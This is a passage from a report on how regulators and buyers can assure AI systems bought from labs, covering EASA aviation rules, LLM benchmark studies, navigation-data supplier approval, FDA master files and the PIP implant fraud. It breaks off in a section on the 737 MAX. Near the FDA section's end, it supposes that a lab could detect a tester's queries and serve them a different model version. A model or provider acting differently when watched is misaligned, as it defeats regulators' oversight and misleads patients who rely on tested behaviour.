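Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's account of the proposal. An organisation would define the conditions in which its system will work and show that the training and test data represent those conditions. It would keep the data sets independent, trace where the data came from and monitor performance in service. The system could not keep learning while in use, and every model update would go through a controlled and documented process.

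A company that trains a small model to find cracks in photographs of engine blades could do all this, but an airline that rents a language model does not know what the lab trained it on and cannot document an update nobody has told it about.

The proposal may not have been written with language models in mind. It builds on EASA's March 2024 guidance, which covered machine learning but left large language models for later issues of the guidance. EASA (2026) released the newest draft in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems.

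Industry standards are also unfinished. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, a standard from a joint European and American working group on AI in aviation. It also lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools in general.

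### When a tool needs qualification

EASA has a separate strand for AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this strand alongside the rulemaking and lists troubleshooting support as one use of AI in aircraft maintenance.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) set out a test for when such a tool needs qualification, meaning evidence that it is reliable enough for its job. If someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, the tool may not need qualification. If the organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper states a policy and has no legal force, and EASA expects each field of aviation to apply its own version of the test.

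Aircraft software engineers have long used a similar test. Under their main standard, DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the result. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, usually doesn't need qualification because the engineers test the program it produces.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA's. Halldale quotes it as saying that AI used in maintenance must meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable. EASA's test would allow a maintenance tool that nobody can fully explain, as long as somebody verifies everything it produces.

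The mechanic's assistant produces several outputs, which differ in how easily a mechanic can verify them.

| Output | How the mechanic can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a procedure | Compare it with the page in the airline's own copy of the manual | Very little, if he reads the whole page |
| The list of pages to consult | Open each page | A relevant page that the search left out |
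| The likely cause of the fault | Carry out the tests in the manual | A second fault that the assistant did not mention |

The wording of a procedure could pass EASA's test, but only if the mechanic checks it against the airline's controlled copy of the manual. If he instead follows the assistant's link to a page in the assistant's own index, an outdated page will match the outdated answer, so the check is not independent.

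The list of pages is harder to verify. A mechanic can check the three listed pages by opening them, but to confirm that no other page belongs on the list, he would have to search the manual himself, which is the work the airline bought the assistant to save him.

The airline can avoid relying on the assistant's diagnosis by having mechanics use the assistant only to find the right chapter of the manual faster, then follow the manual's fault-finding procedure from start to finish. This saves less time than skipping steps would. If the airline wants mechanics to skip steps based on the assistant's diagnosis, it is relying on the output, and under EASA's test the assistant should be qualified.

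### Who shows that the checking is real

An airline has an incentive to claim that its mechanics check everything, because this spares it the cost of qualification, and adding "the mechanic must read the cited page" to a procedure costs almost nothing. EASA's paper warns regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

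The airline has to supply most of the evidence, because it employs the mechanics, plans their shifts and decides how much time they have for a check. The vendor can add logs of which pages the mechanics opened and for how long. The lab has no evidence to add on this point.

The airline could measure how well its mechanics catch errors by planting some. Suppose that, in a training exercise, it gives them 200 answers with known faults, mixed in with correct ones, and they catch 160. Their catch rate is 80%, and the true figure probably lies between 74% and 85%, which is far short of full verification. Even if they caught all of 300 planted errors, the airline could say with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 1%.

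Mechanics are also likely to check more carefully in an exercise than at the end of a night shift, so the result is probably an upper limit. Their checking may also get worse with time. EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals and found concern that people's knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over their tasks. A mechanic who has let the assistant find his pages for five years may be slower to notice a missing one, so the airline would need to repeat the exercise.

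### What the airline can show about the model

If the checking is inadequate, the airline has to show that the assistant itself is reliable. EASA's paper suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants. The table lists some of them alongside the evidence available to an airline that can access the model only through an interface.

| What a regulator might ask | What the airline can show | What it needs from others |
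|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, and what should nobody use it for? | Its own written limits on use | Any restrictions set by the vendor or lab |
| Does it work in normal, abnormal and unusual cases? | Results on questions from its own fleet | From the vendor, the passages behind each answer |
| How did the developers choose the data, and is it representative? | The manuals and records it supplied | From the lab, an account of the training data |
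| How would anyone notice a fall in performance? | Repeated tests and mechanics' reports | From the lab, notice of model changes |
| What can the authority inspect? | Its own procedures, test records and training records | Access to the vendor's pipeline and the lab's test records |

The airline can answer the performance questions by running its own test on real faults. It could then ask the authority to accept the assembled assistant for a limited set of tasks, without claiming anything about the model alone.

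The results would hold only until the lab changed the model. A contract for a specific dated version could keep them valid until the lab retired that version. The airline could also choose a vendor that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. The vendor would then decide when the model changes, though the model might be somewhat worse than the lab's.

### Lufthansa's troubleshooting assistant

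The Lufthansa Group investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model under an Innovation Partnership Contract with EASA. Such a contract lets a company and the agency study a real application together, but it is not an approval.

EASA's (2025) AI conference agenda lists a one-hour session for the group's three presenters on 28 August 2025. One of them, Martin Ricklin of Swiss International Airlines, also joined a panel on AI tools in approved organisations. Neither the agenda nor EASA's press release names the model, gives an error rate or explains how mechanics were to check the answers.

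The group's maintenance company, Lufthansa Technik, has a programme with Microsoft that includes more than 50 uses of AI on Microsoft's cloud. If the troubleshooting assistant were built the same way on another lab's model, the cloud company would be between the airline and the lab.

The collaboration with EASA has not given the group a settled standard. In April 2026 the group's head of strategy, Tamur Goudarzi Pour, said AI was "wild west a bit for us as an industry" and that he wanted airlines to work out minimum requirements with IATA, their trade association (CAPA, *Lufthansa Group EVP highlights need for AI standards in aviation*, 2026). He was speaking about AI in general, not this assistant.

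### Twelve models in a simulated cockpit

Researchers outside the airlines and labs have published more detailed results. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models carry out emergency procedures in two small aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The researchers built a simulated cockpit from the aircraft's handbooks. The model plays the pilot who monitors the instruments and works the switches while somebody else flies. It can read a gauge or move the fuel selector, but the engine restarts only if the model has taken the necessary steps.

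The researchers built 73 tasks from 12 types of emergency and ran 12 models three times on each, for a total of 2,628 runs. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal and broke no safety rules. Correcting a switch later did not cancel an earlier violation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which newer models have since overtaken, scored highest at 72.6%. The weakest model scored 12.3%. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restoring engine power, but left another required item undone. In just 20 of the failed runs, the model finished the task but broke a safety rule.

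GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs, and in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 28 tasks (0.726³ × 73). Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and an airline planning a qualification test would learn more from a list of those tasks than from its average success rate. Testing each task once would not be enough to produce the list, because 31% of the combinations of model and task, across all the models, had both successes and failures.

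Yuan and colleagues also read 557 failed runs from four models. In 54% of them, the model left out or undid a step that it had handled correctly in another run of the same type of emergency, and gave no reason. In 39%, it gave a reason that conflicted with the handbook. One model, restoring electrical power after a fire, left the standby battery off because it treated this as part of the fire procedure. Several models made the same mistakes where general flying knowledge differs from the handbook. On the 20 tasks of the types where this was most common, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40% of the time, against 80% on a comparison set.

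The models had no access to the handbook's emergency procedures and couldn't search a checklist, so these results don't show how a retrieval assistant would perform. They do show why the operational content matters, since a model that knows a lot about aircraft can still be wrong about a specific one.

The study came from Beihang University in Beijing and used public handbooks and models that others can also use, so a vendor, an airline or an authority could have done the same work. For most airliners, the airline would be better placed than the lab to do it because it has the manuals. But the researchers could not rule out that the handbooks were in the models' training data, and only the labs could settle that. The analysis of failures also relied on the text of the models' reasoning, which a lab can choose to withhold.

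EASA's exemption for verified outputs is less useful in a cockpit than in a hangar, because a crew dealing with an engine fire has little time to verify anything. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, helps crews compare their options. Ryan quotes its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", but the maker would need trials with crews to find out whether the pilot can check the system's advice during an emergency.

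### An assistant for drone safety rules

*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes a system much closer to the mechanic's assistant. It answers questions about EASA's drone rules and helps with the early steps of a risk assessment. The Swiss aviation authority supported the researchers, who are at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences.

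The system searches rules that were divided into passages by hand, one for each article or piece of guidance, so that software would not cut a requirement in half. For each question, it runs one search for similar meaning and another for matching words. It then merges and reranks the results and passes up to ten passages to the model. The model has to cite its passages and say when the evidence is insufficient. The system also stores everything the model received, so a reviewer can reconstruct how it reached an answer.

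The search returned the right passage first for every question that used the wording of the rules, and for 75% of the questions that the researchers had rephrased, whether with synonyms or more thoroughly. Even when the search was perfect, the retrieved text fully supported only half of the answers.

The test was very small. The paper reports five passages and 15 questions, but five questions of each type cannot produce a score of 75%. All the search results fit four passages and 12 questions, so "half of the answers" would mean two out of four.

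In the risk assessment test, the researchers described five drone operations and asked for four classifications of each, repeating every request ten times. The system gave consistent answers 91.7% of the time, and its most common answer was right 81.8% of the time. It was 83.3% consistent but only 66.6% accurate when choosing the regulatory pathway. Some of the accuracy figures are impossible for five operations. An airline that asks its assistant the same question ten times can therefore measure how consistent the answer is, but still needs to check the manual to know whether it is right.

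A vendor is the natural party to produce these results, because the search test requires a record of which passages the software retrieved. An operator could also produce them if the vendor shared those records. Marking the classifications also requires experts at the operator or the authority who know the right answers. The lab could have supplied neither the retrieval records nor the right answers. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download, so a vendor running its own copy could keep it unchanged for as long as the test results need to stay valid.

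### Data suppliers with their own approval

Aviation already has one type of supplier that is approved to provide information rather than to build or repair aircraft. Airliners follow routes stored in a navigation database, which contains the positions of runways, radio beacons and waypoints and the steps of each approach. A supplier collects data published by many governments and converts them to a common format, and then the same firm or another one packs them for a particular navigation computer. Airlines load a new file every 28 days and could not recheck all of it each time, even though a wrong altitude could send an aircraft into a hillside.

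EU law puts duties on the data supplier. Since 2019, Part-DAT, an annex to Regulation 2017/373, has required companies that provide databases for certified aircraft equipment to hold their own certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues letters of acceptance to suppliers whose processes meet DO-200B, an industry standard for handling aeronautical data. The letters are based on FAA guidance rather than a separate licensing law, but an airline can use them to show that its data come from a supplier the FAA has assessed.

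Both systems distinguish two types of supplier.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A database that meets agreed quality requirements | A database that also works with specified aircraft equipment |
| Who has confirmed that it suits the equipment | Nobody yet | The supplier, with the company that holds the equipment's design approval |
| Closest match in an AI supply chain | A lab with a general model | A vendor that has tested a particular model version in its product |

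The quality requirements cover accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The assurance level sets how strict the process must be, based on the harm bad data could do. Under Part-DAT, nominated staff must attest that each release meets the requirements and that the supplier followed its procedures.

When a Part-DAT supplier finds an error in a database it has released, it must tell its customers and, where relevant, the equipment's design approval holder. If the error could make a flight unsafe, it must also tell the authority. The supplier reports mistakes in the original data to whoever published that data. Airlines must report dangerous errors to the supplier, warn their crews and stop using the affected data.

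Even when the supplier is certified, the airline must load the current database on time and unaltered. If the supplier adds the airline's own data on request, such as a private procedure, the airline remains responsible for that data and for keeping it up to date.

An accident from before these approvals shows the danger when parts of the system don't match, in this case the navigation database and the chart. In December 1995 the crew of American Airlines flight 965, descending towards Cali in Colombia, selected R in the flight computer to fly to a beacon called Rozo. The chart gave R as Rozo's identifier, but in the database R referred to Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and Rozo was stored under its full name. The aircraft turned the wrong way, the crew lost track of their position, and 159 people died when it hit a mountain. A US jury later assigned 75% of the fault to the airline, 17% to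 Jeppesen, which supplied the data, and 8% to Honeywell, which made the computer.

### What would carry over to AI suppliers

Rules like Part-DAT would work differently for a retrieval pipeline's copy of the manual than for its search function. The copy resembles a navigation database because it has a known original, which the search function and the language model lack.

| Requirement | Runway position in a database | Manual text in an index | Language model's answer |
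|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches the published survey | Matches the manufacturer's text | Experts have to judge it |
| Resolution | Enough decimal places | Passages small enough to cite precisely | No clear equivalent |
| Assurance level | Set by the harm an error could do | Same | Same |
| Traceability | Leads back to the government's publication | Leads back to a page and revision | A citation shows a source, but may not support the sentence |
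| Timeliness | Valid for the current 28 days | Current revision | Dated model version |
| Completeness | Every required runway is there | Every page and drawing is there | Nobody has a list of everything it should know |
| Format | The aircraft's computer can read it | The search software can read it | The product can use it |

An authority could apply most of Part-DAT to the index with few changes. The vendor would get each revision from the manufacturer or the airline, use software to compare every passage with the original, and sign a statement for each release. The airline's own fault records would correspond to the data it asks a database supplier to add, and the airline would remain responsible for them.

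Very strict standards are practical when there is a known original to check against. International rules long set a target for "essential" aeronautical data of no more than one corrupted item in 100,000. A supplier can meet it by comparing each item with its source and protecting the file with a checksum, a number that changes if anyone alters the contents. A lab has no list of correct answers to check its model against, so it has to test a sample. To show with 95% confidence that the model misreads fewer than one passage in 100,000, the lab would need about 300,000 test passages with no errors, and experts would have to mark them.

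The reporting duties do not depend on an original. If the search returned the wrong page for the antenna procedure, the vendor could warn every airline using the same index, and report to the authority if the mistake was dangerous. It could also tell the lab that the model had invented a procedure from a drawing. But the rule would need a new definition of an error, because a model that misreads one passage in a hundred may be performing as promised, whereas a wrong runway position is a defect in the database. Reporting types of failure, such as invented removal procedures, would make more sense than reporting every wrong answer.

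Frequent updates need not rule out supplier approval either, since navigation databases change every 28 days. Airlines know the update dates in advance, and a supplier can list every entry that differs from the previous release. A lab could announce its update dates just as easily, but it could not list every answer that will change, so the vendor would have to rerun its tests before switching to each new version.

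Airlines bring in so little of a lab's revenue that it may see no reason to apply for an aviation approval. Part-DAT suggests an alternative, because it lets a certified supplier use data from outside the official sources if the supplier or another data provider has verified and validated them. By analogy, an approved vendor could use an unapproved lab's model if the vendor tested each version in its own product. The vendor would then hold something like a Type 2 approval, which it has more reason than the lab to seek because its customers are airlines. It would still need the lab to promise not to change the model without notice.

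Some vendors already seek EASA's opinion voluntarily. Aircraft IT's *Lido mPilot receives EASA Non-Technical Objection Letter supporting EFB operational approval* (2026) describes one case, a Lufthansa Systems navigation app that pilots use on an electronic flight bag (a tablet or similar device that replaces paper documents). EASA evaluated the app against EU rules on air operations, and airlines that adopt it can expect their own approval process to be simpler. A similar evaluation of a maintenance assistant could save each airline from repeating the vendor's tests of the index and search, but the vendor would have to retest the whole assistant whenever the lab changed the model.

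## Medical devices: evidence sent straight to the regulator

An aviation authority that wants to know how a lab trained its model can ask the airline or the vendor, but neither is likely to know. In the US, a supplier can send confidential evidence straight to the medical device regulator, the FDA, in a device master file. The FDA can then use it to assess a customer's product without showing the customer the evidence. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on whether AI labs could use master files too.

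### How a master file works

Device makers depend on other firms for parts and services. A company that makes hip implants may buy its alloy from a supplier that keeps the recipe secret, and the FDA can't properly judge the implant without knowing about the alloy. FDA's *Device Master Files*, a guide for such suppliers, describes these steps:

1. The supplier sends the FDA a file about its material, process, factory or test data. The FDA doesn't prescribe the contents, but the file must have substance and include trade secrets or other confidential business information.
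2. The FDA acknowledges the file and gives it a number.
3. The supplier gives the device maker a letter that authorises the FDA to use the file for a named device.
4. The maker includes the letter in its own application to sell the device.
5. FDA reviewers read the file together with the application, and may inspect the supplier's premises.

The device maker may never see the master file, although gaps or errors in it can hurt the maker's application. One file can support many customers' applications. Formlabs, which makes 3D printers, advertises its master files to device makers as a way to cut costs and speed up approval.

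Having a master file does not mean that the FDA has approved its contents. An older FDA guideline explains that the agency keeps the file until an application refers to it, and training slides from NSF International (2022) state that the FDA does not review the file separately. So a supplier can truthfully say it has a master file even if no reviewer has opened it. Filing is voluntary, and the device maker still has to show that the finished device is safe and effective. By contrast, a certified supplier of navigation data has legal duties of its own.

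### A diagnostic tool on a lab's model

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads emergency patients' notes and blood results and warns the doctor of a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The tool queries an AI lab's language model over the internet. The company is the vendor and, in FDA terms, the device manufacturer.

Some tools like the clot tool are not legally medical devices. The FDA updated its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. Under that guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether the software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it, and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. We assume here that the clot tool is a device.

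Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what the FDA thinks a lab's file could contain. The table compares those items with the work the clot tool's maker would still have to do.

| Subject | What the lab would file | What the maker must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training | The model's architecture and the origin of its training data | Whether the tool can read the notes that its customers' doctors write |
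| Weaknesses | Supported uses, known limitations and failure modes | Whether the finished tool fails in ways the maker knows of or can think of |
| Medical performance | Results on health benchmarks, including for subgroups of patients | How many clots the tool catches, and how many false alarms it gives, in each group |
| Safety behaviour | The model's built-in guardrails | Whether the tool stays on its task and admits uncertainty |
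| Updates | What the lab commits to when it changes the model | Whether the tool still works after each change |
| Records | Which logs are available | Whether the maker can trace a wrong warning to its cause |

The maker's column is long because the FDA wants to evaluate the product as hospitals will use it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, quotes the agency in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as excluding "the foundation model standing alone" from what it wants to evaluate. A foundation model is a general-purpose model such as the lab's. The FDA suggests laboratory-style tests first, then confirmation in conditions closer to real care. For example, the maker might run the tool in a working hospital, hide its warnings from staff, and compare those warnings with the final diagnoses.

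A master file could help the FDA check whether the maker's test cases were also in the lab's training data, which the maker cannot determine itself. Suppose the maker tests its tool on 2,000 anonymised cases from a public collection. If the lab trained its model on the same collection, the model may have memorised some of the diagnoses, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well the tool works on new patients. The FDA warns about this kind of contamination. A reviewer with both the lab's account of its training data and the maker's test plan could look for the overlap.

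The system works less well for known failures. Suppose the lab has found that its model confuses two units for D-dimer, a blood test for clots, and that the same result is about twice as large in one unit as in the other. A reviewer who reads this in the file could ask the maker to test the tool with both units, presumably without explaining why. But if the lab discovers the problem after the tool is on sale and adds it to the file, the regulator may have no pending application that would lead anyone to read it. Neither the maker nor the hospital would learn of the fault from the file. The hospital would also lack the kind of model card that American health-record software has had to provide. The EU's amended AI Act is more useful here because it can require a supplier to tell the provider about known failures directly.

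### When the lab changes or retires the model

The guide to master files calls it "necessary" for a supplier to notify its customers before changing its product or operations. The FDA had materials and factories in mind, but a lab that filed a master file would have the same reason to give notice, since a new model could make the clot tool different from the device the FDA reviewed.

The FDA suggests that a lab's file could include commitments about updates. But a device maker that cannot read the file won't know what the lab has promised, so it will need the same promise in its contract. Hall Render advises makers to look at their contractual and technical controls over versions, audit rights, notice of updates, incident response and contingency plans.

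If the lab gives no notice, the maker has to detect the change itself. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough. This should reveal a large change within a day, but a language model's score can vary from night to night even when nobody has changed the model. If the maker investigates whenever the score crosses a threshold that chance alone would cross one night in 20, it will have about 18 false alarms a year. With a threshold that chance would cross one night in 1,000, it will have roughly one every three years but miss more of the smaller changes.

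Even when the maker knows about an update, a small test may not show whether it did any harm. In an invented example, the maker tests both versions of a model on records from 100 patients with confirmed clots. The old model catches 92 and the new one catches 86, missing eight that the old one caught and catching two that it missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. With 300 patients and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries. The maker therefore needs the larger set ready before the update arrives, because collecting confirmed cases of an uncommon condition takes time.

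A model's retirement is harder for a device maker to deal with than an update. Once the FDA has relied on a supplier's master file to approve a device, the supplier cannot withdraw its permission for the FDA to use the file. But this rule does not oblige a lab to keep an old model running. Suppose the lab retires each version 15 months after release. If the device maker needs six months to test a new version and the FDA takes five months to review it, the maker can sell the device with that version for only four months before it has to switch again.

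### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can shorten this cycle by approving some changes before they happen. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that, under such a plan, the FDA authorises the changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without filing another. In the invented case, this would save the five months of review and leave nine months of sales.

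A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA express authority for them. The agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The final text widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise changed little from the draft, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

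A company that trains its own model can write all three. For example, it might have a program that reads chest scans and plan to retrain it on 5,000 more images from two new types of scanner. The company would keep the program's design the same, test each new version on a separate set of scans, and release a version only if it caught at least 90% of clots without more false alarms than before.

The maker of the clot tool knows much less about its next model. The maker cannot describe the planned change because it doesn't choose the training data or method, and the lab may not have decided what the next version will be. It can assess the effects only by testing the new model. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance, even when the maker is changing its own prompts or search software.

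The maker could try to plan for its own switch to a new version rather than for the lab's update. The plan would name the dated version now in use and allow a later one from the same lab if it passed a fixed test on, say, 300 confirmed clots and several thousand patients without a clot. The old version would have to stay unchanged and available while the maker tested the new one. If the lab replaced the model under the same name, patients would already depend on the new version before the test began.

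A pass would also cover only what the test measured. The new model might catch as many clots as the old one but word its warnings more confidently, so doctors order scans with less thought than before. It is not clear whether the FDA would accept a plan for a model that does not exist yet. The agency has asked for views on changes that start with the lab, and its options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change.

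Under the FDA's quality management rules, a design change to a device already on sale triggers new checks. But Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that generative AI may change continuously, or perform worse without any distinct modification, so there may be no event to trigger the checks.

### What the FDA has said since 2024

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in medical devices at its first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. Before the meeting, the FDA named the unpredictability of an underlying foundation model as one of its main concerns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA advisory committee to roll up sleeves on generative AI this week*. At the meeting, Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division on software reliability, listed models from outside the device company among the scientific challenges for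 regulators, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

The committee wanted makers to report how repeatable a device's answers are, how often it invents facts and how serious its errors are. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, the committee thought makers might find this difficult when someone else owns the model, and that information about the model's training data might be important in such cases. But the lab holds that information too. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health.

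*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, is the FDA's most detailed statement on the subject. It contains 26 questions, including how makers should detect and evaluate a lab's changes and what would make a voluntary master file useful. It is neither final nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

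The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it will readily do so, because it has offered a similar trade for other devices but been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legislation.

More monitoring after sale would make hospitals' evidence more important, since they know which patients turned out to have clots. The FDA asked how to divide this monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is persuasive for the laboratory tests,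 but the companies still depend on hospitals for the diagnoses.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. No new guidance on generative AI devices seems to have followed by early December. Covington expected formal policy to take months or years, since the FDA published its earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, its action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years after that.

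### Few precedents, and no known file from a lab

Accounts differ on whether the FDA has already authorised a generative AI device. In September 2026 Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281). It describes the product as a language model that talks to patients while a fixed protocol makes the decisions, under a clinician's supervision. The department may not count this as a generative AI device, because the model does not decide on treatment. Either way, the clearance is a weak precedent for a tool whose diagnosis comes from a lab's model.

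Several other products have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company more help from the FDA during development and review but does not allow it to sell the device. They include tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners.

There is no public record of an AI lab filing a master file for a foundation model, but the files are confidential, so a lab could have filed one without announcing it. Innolitics reports that the FDA's minutes of a 2024 meeting include a suggestion to use the master file programme for a model inside another company's device, so the idea predates the August paper.

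The FDA acknowledges that labs have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab can prepare a file for $300,000 or answer each device maker's questions separately for $20,000. The file saves money once more than 15 makers ask. But a lab that refuses to answer spends nothing, so the saving matters only to labs that were already willing to help. Innolitics thinks labs might publish more about their models to attract medical customers. That is plausible if device makers start to choose models on that basis, though medical devices may be too small a market to influence the largest labs.

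### PIP's implants

A regulator can also receive false evidence through a confidential channel. The case of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did not involve a master file, but it shows a similar risk. A certifier relied on documents that described a different product from the one PIP was selling.

PIP made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's quality system and design documents. The documents described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder later admitted that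 staff hid evidence of the unapproved silicone from inspectors.

French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. PIP became insolvent, so some of the women sued TÜV.

An auditor might have detected the fraud from invoices, without laboratory tests. To use invented figures, if PIP had sold 100,000 implants in a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, it would have needed 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices showed only five tonnes of the approved silicone, the auditor would have known that most of the gel came from somewhere else. The check works because it compares the company's account of its product with records that a supplier also holds.

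### When a certifier must look further

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sought €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device directive required of a notified body. The EU court answered in February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15).

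The directive allowed a notified body to visit without notice and to test products, but did not require it to do so in every case. The court concluded that TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records.

The directive also required a notified body to restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer no longer met the requirements. A notified body could not carry out this duty if it were free to ignore signs of a problem, so the court held that once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that the system was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from the notified body.

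Schmitt lost when the case returned to Germany, because the court found no sign of fraud that should have alerted TÜV. In a separate case, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

The EU court's rule gives a certifier a reason to act on suspicious evidence but much less reason to look for it. A certifier that reads only what a company chooses to send may never find anything suspicious. The Medical Device Regulation has since changed the inspection rules, requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products or production. They must also make unannounced visits to suppliers where appropriate, although it is unclear what such a visit to an AI lab would involve.

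### What the FDA could test in a lab's file

The FDA is a public authority that the device maker does not choose, so it avoids some of the commercial pressures that a notified body faces. It can also inspect the holder of a master file while it reviews a customer's application. But a lab's file would be of limited use if reviewers could only read it and not test its contents, some of which are much easier to test than others.

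| What the lab files | How the FDA could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Ask the same questions of the same model version | Whether the model had seen the questions in training |
| Known failures | Try to reproduce them | Failures that the lab left out |
| Origin of the training data | Inspect the lab's records | Data that the lab did not record |
| Commitment to give notice of updates | Compare the lab's release log with the notices that device makers received | Changes missing from the log |

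The FDA is considering whether qualified independent organisations could run benchmarks and maintain the test data. Such an organisation could keep a set of medical cases secret from the lab and the device maker, so that neither could prepare for them, and run them without warning after the device is on sale. It would have to send the cases through the device maker's ordinary connection, because a lab that could recognise the tester's requests could answer them with a different version of the model, much as PIP hid the wrong gel when TÜV visited.

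## When the safety case rests on the user: the Boeing 737 MAX and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

A tester with secret cases can measure how often the clot tool gives a wrong warning, but not how often doctors act on one. Makers of automated products often assume that a trained person will notice a fault and correct it in time. A safety case, the written argument that a product is safe enough for its use, treats that person as a backup component if it relies on this assumption. An engineer who relies on a backup sensor has to show how often it fails. Boeing did not have to show the same for pilots when it designed the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act instead relieves the person in the driving seat of most responsibility while the car drives itself.

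### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to counter this.

MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, they had to cut power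 to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem easily, act immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

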